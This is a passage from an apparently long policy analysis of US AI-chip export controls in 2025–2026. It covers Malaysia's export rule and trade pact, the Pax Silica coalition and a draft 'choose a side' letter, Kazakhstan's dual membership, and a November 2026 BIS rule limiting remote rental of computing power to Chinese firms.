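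The rule uses a "catch-all" power in Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act of 2010, which covers goods not on the country's list of controlled items. Traders must notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead if they know or have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone will misuse the goods, according to The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025). The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* explains that this power concerns weapons of mass destruction.

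That legal basis is narrower than the ministry's announcement, which applied to all exports of such chips. A trader who suspected nothing, or who expected a Chinese buyer to use the chips for an ordinary chatbot, might argue that no permit was necessary. Adding AI chips to the list of controlled items would remove most of this doubt. SpaceDaily's *Malaysia clamps down on export, transit of US-made AI chips* (2025) reports that the ministry was considering this step and called the rule a way to close gaps in the meantime.

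The rule also applies only to chips that leave or pass through Malaysia, not to chips that a Chinese company rents in a Malaysian datacentre. In November 2026, BIS itself restricted large rentals and began to require licences for AI chips going to Malaysia.

### After the Supreme Court's ruling

The agreement with Malaysia takes effect 60 days after both governments confirm completing their legal procedures. Malaysia had not ratified it when the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs in February 2026, so Malaysia's duties under the alignment clauses had not begun.

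On 15 March the new trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the agreement was "not on hold" but "null and void", according to Malay Mail's *Johari* (2026). This went further than the ruling, which removed the legal basis for the American tariff but did not cancel any trade agreement. Malaysia had received no formal notice from Washington that the deal was over. By July Johari was promising to assess the agreement properly and consult members of parliament before deciding on ratification, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026).

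Malaysia lost little at first by delaying ratification. The general US tariff on Malaysian goods fell from 19 to 10 per cent, although products that the agreement had exempted lost their zero rate. Trade with the United States grew by 10.1 per cent in the first four months of the year, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026).

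On 25 November, the US Trade Representative proposed a tariff of 18 per cent on Malaysian goods. It could rise to 25 per cent if Washington is dissatisfied with the talks or with Malaysia's commitments under the agreement, according to Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'*. The agreement therefore remains a source of pressure even though it isn't in force. Washington has not said how much weight it will give to the clauses on export controls.

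Johari now relies on the agreement too, arguing that Malaysia was the first country to sign and that its total tariff must not exceed the promised 19 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia to seek 19% tariff ceiling in US talks until Q1 2027*. He also contests the lower American rate, arguing that Malaysia has no excess capacity and does not belong in the 18 to 25 per cent range at all.

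Geoffrey Williams, an economist quoted in VietnamPlus' *Malaysia steps up tariff talks with US to cap duties at 19%*, thinks Malaysia weakened its position by retreating from trade liberalisation after the ruling. He warns that its chip and electronics industries are now vulnerable, although Johari says the investigation excludes semiconductors for now. Malaysia has until 5 January 2027 to file written comments, and the US expects to set the final rate by the end of March.

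## Pax Silica and the demand to choose a side

In its trade agreement with Malaysia, Washington sought a promise to follow American restrictions on China. It has also tried to win over many governments by offering complete packages of American AI and, since December 2025, membership of Pax Silica, a group that works on AI supply chains. In August 2026 Reuters reported that State Department officials had drafted a letter telling partners that they could not belong to both Pax Silica and a competing group. The countries involved include treaty allies, such as Japan and Australia, and partners without a defence treaty, such as India and Kazakhstan.

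Governments have signed three separate texts in this effort, and news reports often run them together.

| Text | Signatories | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 7 at the launch, 26 a year later | intentions to pursue joint projects and protect sensitive technology |
| AI Opportunity Statement, June 2026 | 35 | shared aims on regulation, investment and access to compute |
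| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10, all of them in Pax Silica | common definitions of what to protect, and plans for working groups |

### American AI as a package

On 23 July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting American AI. Under Executive Order 14320, groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages for particular countries or regions. Each package combines chips and servers with cloud services, AI models, security measures and applications for fields such as healthcare or farming. The government offers loans, guarantees and other financial help for the packages it selects. The order did not relax export controls, so companies still need licences wherever BIS requires them.

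The argument for such a programme is largely about price. The Carnegie Endowment warned in 2025 that American companies could stay ahead in frontier AI and still lose much of the developing world. Chinese cloud companies in Southeast Asia typically charged 20 to 40 per cent less than American ones, and Chinese state banks would finance risky projects, while American lenders had paid little attention to AI. The US Export-Import Bank has a programme to help American companies compete with Chinese ones in ten industries, but between 2020 and 2023 two of those industries, renewable energy and wireless communications, received 88 per cent of its support. Carnegie wanted Washington to lend more and to ask for narrow commitments in return, such as matching export controls and removing Chinese networking equipment from sensitive systems.

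In New Delhi in February 2026, American officials offered allies "sovereign AI technologies", and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, rejected global governance of AI in favour of "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). American export law would still apply to the chips, so allies would have less sovereignty than the word suggests.

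In March 2026, nearly eight months after the order, the Commerce Department invited companies to propose packages. Evidence that it has since delivered a finished package is hard to find. The large chip sales to the Gulf came from bilateral deals that Trump had announced before he signed the order.

### The launch of Pax Silica

The United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. The UAE and the Netherlands attended without signing, according to KBS World's *Pax Silica*, and joined later. The name combines the Latin word for peace with silica, the compound manufacturers refine into silicon. Jacob Helberg of the State Department created and runs the group.

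ANI's *US forms Pax Silica with allies* (2025) reports that the signatories intend to pursue joint projects in minerals, chipmaking, computing, logistics and energy, to invest together, and to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure from "undue access or control by countries of concern". The declaration is not binding, so members can ignore it without breaking a treaty. It also does not oblige the United States to do anything for members, such as approving their chip licences.

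The State Department said at the launch that Pax Silica was "not about isolating others". Helberg described the strategy more aggressively that month, as building a competitive edge so steep that "no adversary or competitor can scale it", according to Mother Jones' *Tech Bros and the Trump administration are building an AI empire* (2026). Both descriptions could be accurate if members only built more factories and mines of their own, but they would conflict once membership limited what a country could do with China.

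Ten more signatories joined at a second summit in Washington in June 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists them as Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the EU, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. Taiwan endorsed the group's principles in a separate statement. By 1 December there were 26 signatories, the most recent being Paraguay.

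### What members get

According to IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026), Helberg calls Pax Silica "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy". So far it has offered little money. In March 2026 the State Department announced a $250 million fund, which has to serve more than twenty partners. At the price used earlier for G42's chips, the whole fund would buy about 8,700 GB300s, a quarter of the number in G42's first licence.

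In July the department invited applications for three awards of between $1 million and $50 million each for a system to check the origin of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals and speed them through customs. Panama's ports will test the system first, under the name Pax Pass. If it works, other members may get it. Faster clearance helps companies that ship servers, and reliable records of origin could help officials spot diversion.

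The largest planned project is a 1,620-hectare manufacturing hub at New Clark City in the Philippines, a US treaty ally. Daily Tribune's *Philippines holds final say on Clark AI hub as talks continue* (2026) gives projections of nearly 200,000 jobs and up to 180 billion pesos in yearly revenue. About 30 companies have expressed interest, but on 1 December Helberg said the two governments were still working out the terms. He named no tenants and gave no timetable.

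The hub would probably not add to the Philippines' computing power. The Philippine ambassador in Washington, Jose Manuel Romualdez, said it would process nickel and other minerals and make components, but would have no datacentres. He also expects the Philippine Congress to debate a law for the project, according to Daily Tribune's *Pax Silica hub to go through Congress* (2026). That would give opponents a chance to change it. People have raised concerns about energy, water and the displacement of indigenous communities.

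Tanner and colleagues summarise a July discussion among AI policy specialists. Several questioned what Pax Silica had to offer, since it had published no framework or roadmap, and some thought its funding too small for its ambitions. The specialists also reported that many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to the best American models. Pax Silica had not protected them in June, when the administration cut allies off from Anthropic's Fable.

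### The AI Opportunity Statement and the EU's signature

At the June summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement on AI opportunity. Only 24 governments and institutions had joined Pax Silica by then, so at least 11 of the 35 signatories were not members. Bahrain was one of these non-members, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*.

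The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is about a page long. The signatories "support" regulation that favours innovation, "plan to deepen" cooperation on supply chains and "intend to work together" on datacentres and access to compute. They will also "explore opportunities" to export AI packages together. They did not set targets or deadlines, or agree to avoid Chinese technology. They welcomed open-source as well as closed models, provided the models are "trusted", but did not define that term.

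The European Commission signed the Pax Silica Declaration for the EU on the same day, 25 June. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) cites more secure chip supply chains, opportunities for European business and better coordination with allies as the reasons. The Commission also argued that international cooperation would contribute to Europe's technological sovereignty. It had just proposed a package for that purpose, including a second Chips Act.

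The timing was awkward, because Washington was still blocking European access to Fable. Although the signature could be seen as a sign of weakness, it committed the EU to little that was new, since the EU had already told Washington in August 2025 that it planned to adopt similar security requirements for chips. Signing also gave the Commission a seat in a group where Germany, Greece and the Netherlands would otherwise have spoken only for themselves.

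### The draft letter

China launched its own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), three weeks after the summit. On 14 August Reuters reported that the State Department was preparing to tell dozens of countries to choose a side. The report, which the Indian Express carried, drew on an internal draft and a conversation with an American official.

Officials addressed the draft to all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, but its main argument concerns the Pax Silica Declaration. They wrote that signing the declaration was "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment", which could not be held "alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". They urged countries to "choose deliberately", because "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". They did not name China or WAICO.

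Some addressees, such as Bahrain, were outside Pax Silica and had never signed the declaration the letter warned them about, while members had signed it only as a non-binding text. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, sees the letter as an attempt to close that gap. One government's letter cannot make another's statement of intent legally binding, although Washington could probably still stop inviting a country to meetings and projects.

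The wording is also open to dispute. A government in both groups could argue that WAICO is not "duplicative", because Pax Silica deals mainly with supply chains and WAICO with cooperation and common standards. Or it could accept that the groups overlap but deny that their expectations conflict. The draft, as reported, does not specify who would settle such a dispute, though in practice Washington would, since it runs Pax Silica.

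The penalty was exclusion from the American-led coalition. Members would lose access to shared investment in AI projects, while the other signatories would lose little more than the prospect of joining. Reuters reported no threat to withhold chip licences, raise tariffs or cut off American models, any of which would have been far more serious. A cautious government might still worry about its licences, but because of American policy in general rather than the draft.

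The draft was undated, and Reuters could not determine when the United States intended to send it or whether officials would change it first. The State Department refused to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". Shortly afterwards, bne IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* described the letter as unsent. There seems to be no later report that anyone sent or received it, and the State Department has not publicly adopted the letter's position. The letter is therefore good evidence of what some American officials wanted, but not of a demand that Washington made.

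Other officials have been more conciliatory. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said on 1 December that the administration was not forcing Indo-Pacific countries to make an "existential choice" between Washington and Beijing, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Colby was talking about the balance of power, not membership of AI groups, so he did not directly contradict the draft. He spoke days before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping for the fourth time in a year, when an ultimatum to China's neighbours would have been oddly timed.

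### Kazakhstan in both groups

Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 25 June and the WAICO agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. Reuters called Kazakhstan the only country known to have joined both. The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan's WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026) also lists Qatar, a Pax Silica member, among WAICO's founders. This is probably a mistake, because RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, published in October, still found no other country in both.

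Madiyev hoped that Pax Silica would bring investment, technology transfer and new industries such as chips, batteries and mineral processing, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan joins U.S.-led Pax Silica initiative*. His government wanted WAICO to bring investment, a say in international AI rules and more cooperation with other members. It offered to host WAICO's first meeting and a regional office. According to RUSI, Kazakhstan joined both because it does not make the core technology it needs and so wants access to both suppliers.

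The United States has its own reasons to keep Kazakhstan in the group. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) reports that the country mined about 40 per cent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 per cent of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors, second only to Canada. Kazakhstan also produces beryllium, tantalum, copper and titanium, and plans to produce gallium, a metal whose supply China dominates. Expelling Kazakhstan would not stop these sales, but it would work against the group's aim of getting minerals from outside China.

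The article also compares what the two groups ask for. Pax Silica members share expectations about screening investments and protecting technology. WAICO is a formal organisation with a founding agreement, but Kazakhstan's published summary of that agreement does not mention sharing data, giving access to computing power, buying Chinese equipment or handling controlled technology. If the summary is complete, the two groups' expectations do not yet conflict, but they could later, for example if WAICO members adopted technical standards that favoured Chinese equipment in datacentres.

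Helberg had discussed this kind of case in January, before WAICO existed. Asked about countries close to China, including Kazakhstan, he distinguished minerals from chip manufacturing and said that "different issues raise different levels of sensitivity". He favoured strict standards and a "trust but verify" approach. That policy is more sensible than the one in the draft letter, because a uranium mine poses little risk to American chips whatever groups the host government has joined, and a datacentre full of those chips needs safeguards whether or not the government belongs to WAICO.

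Kazakhstan wants such datacentres. Its planned Data Center Valley would have a capacity of up to one gigawatt, enough for about 430,000 advanced Nvidia chips if each used as much power as in Humain's latest plan. Kazakhstan is in Country Group D:1, so exporters have needed licences to send it AI chips since 2023. Washington could therefore put much more pressure on it through BIS licensing than by threatening its place in Pax Silica, and BIS could ask for specific safeguards instead of a general declaration of loyalty.

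Kazakh officials did not respond publicly to the report about the letter. On 18 August, four days after the report appeared, the Kazakh and Chinese academies of sciences agreed to build an AI platform for research, according to Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026). Eurasianet treats the agreement as a sign that Kazakhstan would not comply. This is weak evidence, since academies rarely negotiate such agreements in four days and a research platform has little to do with supply chains, but the government did not postpone the agreement.

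Uzbekistan has joined only WAICO but also wants to work with American companies. Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to its president, said on 24 August that American companies had the most advanced chips and models and that Chinese open models were much cheaper. "We would like to have access to both," he said.

Kazakhstan was the only country that had clearly done what the draft letter forbade. It was still in both groups in late November, and there is no report that Washington has punished it.

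### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November the United States signed a further declaration in San Francisco with nine other Pax Silica members: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) adds that Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week. On 1 December he still spoke of nine partners, although he was describing the original ceremony.

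Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text, in which the signatories defined two things they would protect together. "Sensitive technologies" are goods, software, materials and knowledge that would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. "Critical infrastructure" covers the ports, communications, energy and digital systems that AI supply chains depend on. The State Department proposed five working groups, including one on security and one on bringing AI into important industries.

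These definitions are broad enough to cover AI chips, chipmaking machines and perhaps model weights, but the signatories did not list any products or name any hostile country. They supported cooperation in enforcing their "respective policies", which leaves each government with its own export controls. Malaysia's agreement went much further, requiring the country to align with every American control in force. The signatories also did not promise to stay out of other groups, which had been the central demand of the August draft.

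The participants also differed on terminology. The text refers throughout to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, but according to a footnote, some participants take this to mean "artificial intelligence".

The administration soon showed how loose the partnership was. On 20 November, five days after Australia, India and Japan had signed, Trump limited American participation in the new AI accelerator with them. The four countries form the Quad, a diplomatic group that cooperates on Indo-Pacific security. Trump's preference for keeping AI at home conflicts with the shared growth that Helberg had been promising the same governments.

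Australia and Singapore also kept talking to China. Their prime ministers, Anthony Albanese and Lawrence Wong, met Chinese leaders around the summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen, days after their governments signed the San Francisco text. Australia agreed to a dialogue with Beijing on AI safety and governance, and Wong spoke of practical cooperation on AI in healthcare and manufacturing, according to an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

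These contacts show that two of the founding members understood their signatures as compatible with working with China on AI. The Standard goes a little too far in arguing that they expose the limits of Washington's new bloc. Holding a dialogue on AI safety is different from joining a rival organisation, and neither country appears to have joined WAICO. Even the draft letter, as reported, would not have prohibited such talks, and Trump himself was in Shenzhen, meeting both Xi and Vladimir Putin.

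### A real commitment or a cheap signal

Others can infer a government's intentions from its signature only if a government with different intentions would have hesitated to sign. Joining a mutual defence treaty meets that test, because a country might have to fight. Kazakhstan's case suggests that joining Pax Silica does not, since its government signed in Washington while preparing to sign in Shanghai and apparently saw no reason to hesitate over either. American officials seem to have recognised the problem, since the draft letter would have made membership a clearer sign of a government's intentions by making it more burdensome.

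Most of the larger members already restrict technology exports to China or have promised to, so the declaration confirms a choice they made elsewhere. Signing may also risk provoking China, which has shown it can retaliate by restricting critical minerals. Non-binding groups sometimes become more demanding over time. If the new working groups agreed on a list of sensitive products, a government that had accepted the San Francisco definitions would find it harder to argue that a listed product needed no protection.

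For now, though, the evidence better supports the view that joining Pax Silica commits members to little. They have taken on no new legal duties, the fund is small, and, as far as anyone outside the State Department can tell, the only known attempt to attach a penalty never got beyond a draft. Japan's export controls and Taiwan's promised ones are real commitments, but they come from national laws and bilateral bargaining and would exist without Pax Silica.

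If Pax Silica required members to choose a side, membership would mean more, but fewer countries would join. Carnegie warned in 2025 that if Washington refused to coexist with any Chinese technology, it might have to settle for smaller partners such as Costa Rica and Uruguay, while larger countries such as Brazil and Indonesia kept their options open. Costa Rica has since joined Pax Silica, and Brazil and Indonesia have joined WAICO. India is an important exception because it joined Pax Silica, but the group did not require it to choose a side.

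## The November 2026 rule on rented computing power

On 15 November 2026 Singapore and nine other governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology. Within a day BIS released a rule that names Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil as countries with a high risk of diversion. Companies now need a licence to send AI chips to any of the five, unless the buyer is American. Thailand and Brazil have old defence pacts with the United States, and the other three have none.

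The rule also applies to datacentres in countries that BIS has no complaint about, including close allies such as Japan. It limits how much computing power any datacentre outside the United States may rent to companies based in China.

### What Chinese companies could rent

A company that rents AI chips sends its data and programs over a network to chips in someone else's building, and the results come back the same way. Since October 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company or its foreign subsidiary, but BIS did not expressly mention renting. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a commentary by export lawyers, demand for the chips then plummeted in China and rose in nearby countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers. Chinese technology companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance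 and Tencent could rent chips there that they were not able to buy.

The Diffusion Rule would have limited some of this business, but BIS stopped enforcing it in May 2025. In May 2026, BIS guidance confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries could not buy the chips either. Renting from an unrelated owner was then the obvious way for Chinese companies to use Nvidia's newest chips.

### Megaspeed and the timing

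Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built datacentres across South-East Asia. Investigators in Singapore and the United States are examining whether it illegally sent some of the chips to China. Singapore began its investigation in February 2025 and learned only around June that BIS also wanted to check the company's shipments, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. Singapore's government says it has since had little help from American law enforcement or Supermicro, an American server maker it believes was involved in the transactions.

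The case became a scandal on 8 November 2026, when reports appeared of an affair between Jensen Huang and a former Megaspeed executive. Some American officials reportedly suspect the executive of spying for China. Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, and BIS released the rule four days later. On 1 December, however, CNA's *US says Singapore can shape standard for 'trusted AI data centres'* described his departure as brief.

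The scandal probably explains the rule's timing better than its contents. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), calls the rule "long-awaited", so officials had been working on it for some time. Analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions* think officials rushed the final stage, because the document contains several drafting errors. If Megaspeed did send chips to China, it broke existing rules, and a limit on renting would not have stopped it. The new licences for five countries address that problem more directly because they let BIS examine a buyer before the chips ship.

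BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely say that someone else wrote their rules. WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue this one.

### The limit on rented computing power

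BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November, the day it was published. The 90-day delay that some news outlets reported applies only to datacentres that were already serving Chinese customers.

A company now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer AI chips, or servers containing them, if it knows they are going to a datacentre that provides or will provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country. Companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these countries also count. BIS allows no licence exceptions and will decide applications case by case.

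The limit also applies after delivery. BIS treats a change of use as a transfer, so a datacentre that bought chips for local customers needs a licence before it starts renting more of them to a Chinese company than the limit allows. The current owner needs the licence even if it played no part in importing the chips. WilmerHale notes that American operators are not exempt. Microsoft can install chips in Malaysia without a licence, but it would need one to rent a large number of them to Alibaba.

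BIS did not convert the limit into chips, so the National Law Review lawyers did it themselves:

| Nvidia hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB300 rack, with 72 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The figures for the newer chips are estimates. Three GB300 racks have a combined score of about 11.7 million, so if the true score were 3 per cent higher, three racks would be enough to exceed the limit, rather than four.

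This is a low limit. At the price used earlier for G42's chips, 223 of them would cost about $6.4 million, and at the power per chip in Humain's latest plan, they would need about half a megawatt. G42's first licence covered more than 150 times as many chips. The Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer import over twice this much computing power every year as a small order. In May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look closely at datacentres above 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 4,300 of the newest chips.

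A cluster at the limit could not train one of the largest models in a reasonable time. Suppose 758 H100s run for a year at 40 per cent of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, which is 989.5 trillion operations a second:

758 × 989.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

That is less than a tenth of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. But BIS also worries about companies running finished models, for example to coordinate cyber-espionage, and a few hundred chips can do a good deal of that. A low limit also makes it harder for a Chinese company to assemble a large cluster from small rentals.

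### A datacentre in Johor

Imagine that a Malaysian company runs 1,000 B300s in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and has four groups of customers.

| Customer | Chips rented | TPP | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian banks and universities | 620 | 33.5 million | no |
| Singapore company with a parent in Shanghai | 120 | 6.5 million | yes, because of the parent |
| Indonesian start-up training a model for a Chinese company | 110 | 5.9 million | yes, because the work is for a Chinese company |
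| Chinese online retailer, for product recommendations only | 150 | 8.1 million | unclear |

The Singapore company's chips are well below the limit. The Indonesian start-up has no Chinese owner, but BIS also counts computing power that a customer uses to train or supply models for a Chinese company. Together these two customers use 12.4 million TPP, so the datacentre needs a licence whether or not the retailer's chips count.

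This assumes that BIS adds customers together, but the preamble to the rule refers to supplying "an entity" in one place and "companies" in others. If the limit applied to each customer separately, nobody in this example would exceed it. An operator would be unwise to rely on that reading before BIS confirms it.

Moving the start-up's work to a second site in Thailand would help the Malaysian company only if the two sites operated separately, in which case each would be below the limit. BIS adds up "linked data centers", including those with only a digital connection, so it would count the sites together if they shared work or balanced their loads over a network. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

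A Chinese customer could rent 220 B300s from each of ten unconnected operators and have 2,200 chips without any operator exceeding the limit. To train one large model on all the chips, the customer would have to connect them, and BIS could then argue that the datacentres were linked. The customer could run copies of a finished model without connecting them. The limit is therefore better at preventing large training runs than at stopping a Chinese company from serving its users with American chips. BIS can respond by writing to individual companies to require a licence for particular customers or destinations.

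BIS also reads the older 2023 control as requiring a licence if a Chinese company is the main user of a datacentre. The Johor datacentre passes this test because no customer rents more than 15 per cent of its chips. The test depends on a customer's share of the chips, not the amount of computing power. A Chinese company that rented 60 of the 100 chips in a small datacentre could therefore trigger the licence requirement, despite being far below 12 million TPP. The application would probably face a presumption of denial, as direct sales to Chinese companies do, instead of case-by-case review.

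### Checking the customer's customers

Nvidia or a server maker cannot see who rents chips from a datacentre in Johor. BIS therefore expects the seller to get the results of the datacentre's customer checks and be able to produce them. The checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control by anyone in a D:5 country or Macau. Holland & Knight notes that this goes beyond asking where a company is headquartered, because someone in China might control a company without owning most of it. BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the limit by restructuring or spinning off a subsidiary.

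If the datacentre can't or won't supply the information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use. The seller must then resolve the doubt or get a licence before shipping. This gives datacentres a strong reason to cooperate, but it also makes them disclose their customer lists to suppliers, some of which may compete with them. Nvidia, for example, has business interests in cloud computing as well as chips.

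A seller that ships without a licence must also tell the buyer in writing that any later change of use needs BIS's permission. Katten expects the checks to spread to finance. It advises banks that lend to datacentres to add export controls to their loan conditions, and datacentres to reserve the right to audit and cut off customers. A datacentre in Germany with no Chinese customers can still buy as many chips as before, but it will have to show its supplier who its customers are.

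The rule does not cover computing power in the United States, because BIS's legal powers cover exports and chips in an American datacentre have never left the country. A Chinese company could therefore lawfully rent computing power in Texas that the rule would bar it from renting in Johor. Analysts quoted by The Straits Times doubt that large American cloud companies would take the risk of renting to Chinese companies, especially direct competitors.

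### Recommender systems and existing contracts

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems" because it considers them less of a security threat. These systems rank or suggest products and content, such as the next video on a social network. To qualify, a system must do nothing else, and it cannot generate text, images, audio, video or software. The supplier must also report the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks it carried out.

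It is unclear how the exemption works in a datacentre with mixed customers, like the one in Johor. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says it applies when access is "only being provided" for recommender systems. On a strict reading, the datacentre would lose the exemption for its retailer because it also serves the other two customers, and would have to count 20.5 million TPP. The use would be hard to track in any case, because the chips that recommend videos can also train a chatbot.

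Katten found a more basic contradiction between the preamble and the regulation's text. In the preamble, BIS writes that operators serving recommender systems need a licence after 90 days, but the regulation exempts them. A regulation's text normally prevails over its preamble, but Katten recommends checking with BIS before relying on the exemption.

Datacentres that were already supplying a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies before 19 November must have received a licence, not just applied for one, within 90 days (by 17 February 2027) to continue. BIS did not define "significant volume" for this purpose, though A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to assume that it means more than 12 million TPP. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have 30 days to arrive under the old terms.

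### Can BIS control a service?

The 2018 export control act covers goods, software and technology, and a company that rents out computing power sends none of these to its customer. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* recounts that BIS reached the same conclusion in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014. BIS later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over cloud access to chips, and WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed such a law. Congress has not passed the bill.

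BIS has tried to solve the problem by regulating the chips instead of the rental. Export controls have long depended on what the buyer will do with a product, so BIS has a strong argument for requiring a licence for new sales of chips to a datacentre that will serve Chinese companies.

The rule's legal basis is weaker for chips that are already abroad, because BIS has to treat a new rental contract as a transfer of hardware even though the machines' owner and location don't change. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) concludes that BIS has extended licensing to services that companies provide using controlled goods.

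Requiring a licence is even harder to justify for contracts that began before the rule, because nothing about them has changed. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift. That may be why BIS threatens these datacentres with "future export restrictions" if they carry on without one. Even if a court decided that BIS could not forbid the rental, BIS could still refuse to let the datacentre buy more chips. That threat may be enough to make a business comply if it has to replace its hardware every few years.

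BIS's claim that the 2023 control always covered a datacentre's main user is the most open to challenge. BIS encourages companies that broke this rule to report themselves. The National Law Review lawyers ridicule the claim as retroactive. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* also treats renting to such users as legal until November 2026. BIS could reply that its old opinions concerned cloud computing in general, whereas the 2023 control covered chips exported "for" a Chinese company. That is plausible for a datacentre built for a single Chinese tenant, but much less so for an ordinary one where a Chinese customer gradually came to use more than half of the computing power.

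Congress may settle the question for future rentals. Leah Fahy of Capital Economics, a research firm, expects this year's defence bill to include further limits on China's remote access to American technology. Companies can send BIS their objections until 19 January 2027.

### Licences for five countries

The licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil applies however the buyer plans to use the chips. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

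BIS will review applications case by case. According to another lawyers' note in the National Law Review (2026), it will consider the effect on American security, how well the country's export controls work and how far it coordinates with BIS on enforcement. A Malaysian datacentre company has little influence over the last two, so its chances depend partly on how its government behaves. This gives the government a reason to do what Washington wants. Washington no longer needs Malaysia to ratify their trade agreement to have this leverage.

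On paper, BIS now treats Singapore less favourably than Saudi Arabia:

| Destination | Licence for AI chips | Starting point for applications |
|---|---|---|
| China, other D:5 countries and Macau | required | denial, with case-by-case review of some weaker chips for China and Macau |
| Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil | required, except for American companies | case by case |
| Most D:1 and D:4 countries, such as Kazakhstan and Saudi Arabia | required | approval |
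| UAE | required, except for named organisations | approval |
| Most other countries, such as Japan and Poland | not required | does not apply |

A presumption of approval can still mean a long wait, as the Gulf states found after 2023. The table shows that joining an American-led group did not protect Singapore. BIS put Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, in the same category as Brazil and Indonesia, which have joined China's rival organisation.

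American companies and their suppliers can ship chips to the companies' own datacentres in the five countries without a licence. The exporter has to report each transaction to BIS by the first business day of the following month, giving the parties, their ultimate parents, the chip model, its TPP and the quantity. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*, Ramkishen Rajan of the National University of Singapore said that "two companies in the same building" could face quite different rules. The exemption is based on the assumption that American companies are less likely to divert chips, but it also gives them an advantage over local competitors, who have to wait for a licensing decision.

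For the UAE, the rule mostly continues the arrangement of July 2026. BIS had moved the UAE out of Country Group D:4, so it had to name the country separately to keep the licence requirement. The organisations that BIS exempted in July still need no licence to import chips, but the limit on renting should apply to them as it does everywhere else. G42 may be able to import 35,000 chips without a licence, but it would need one to rent more than 222 B300s to Chinese companies.

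### Chips that Chinese companies design

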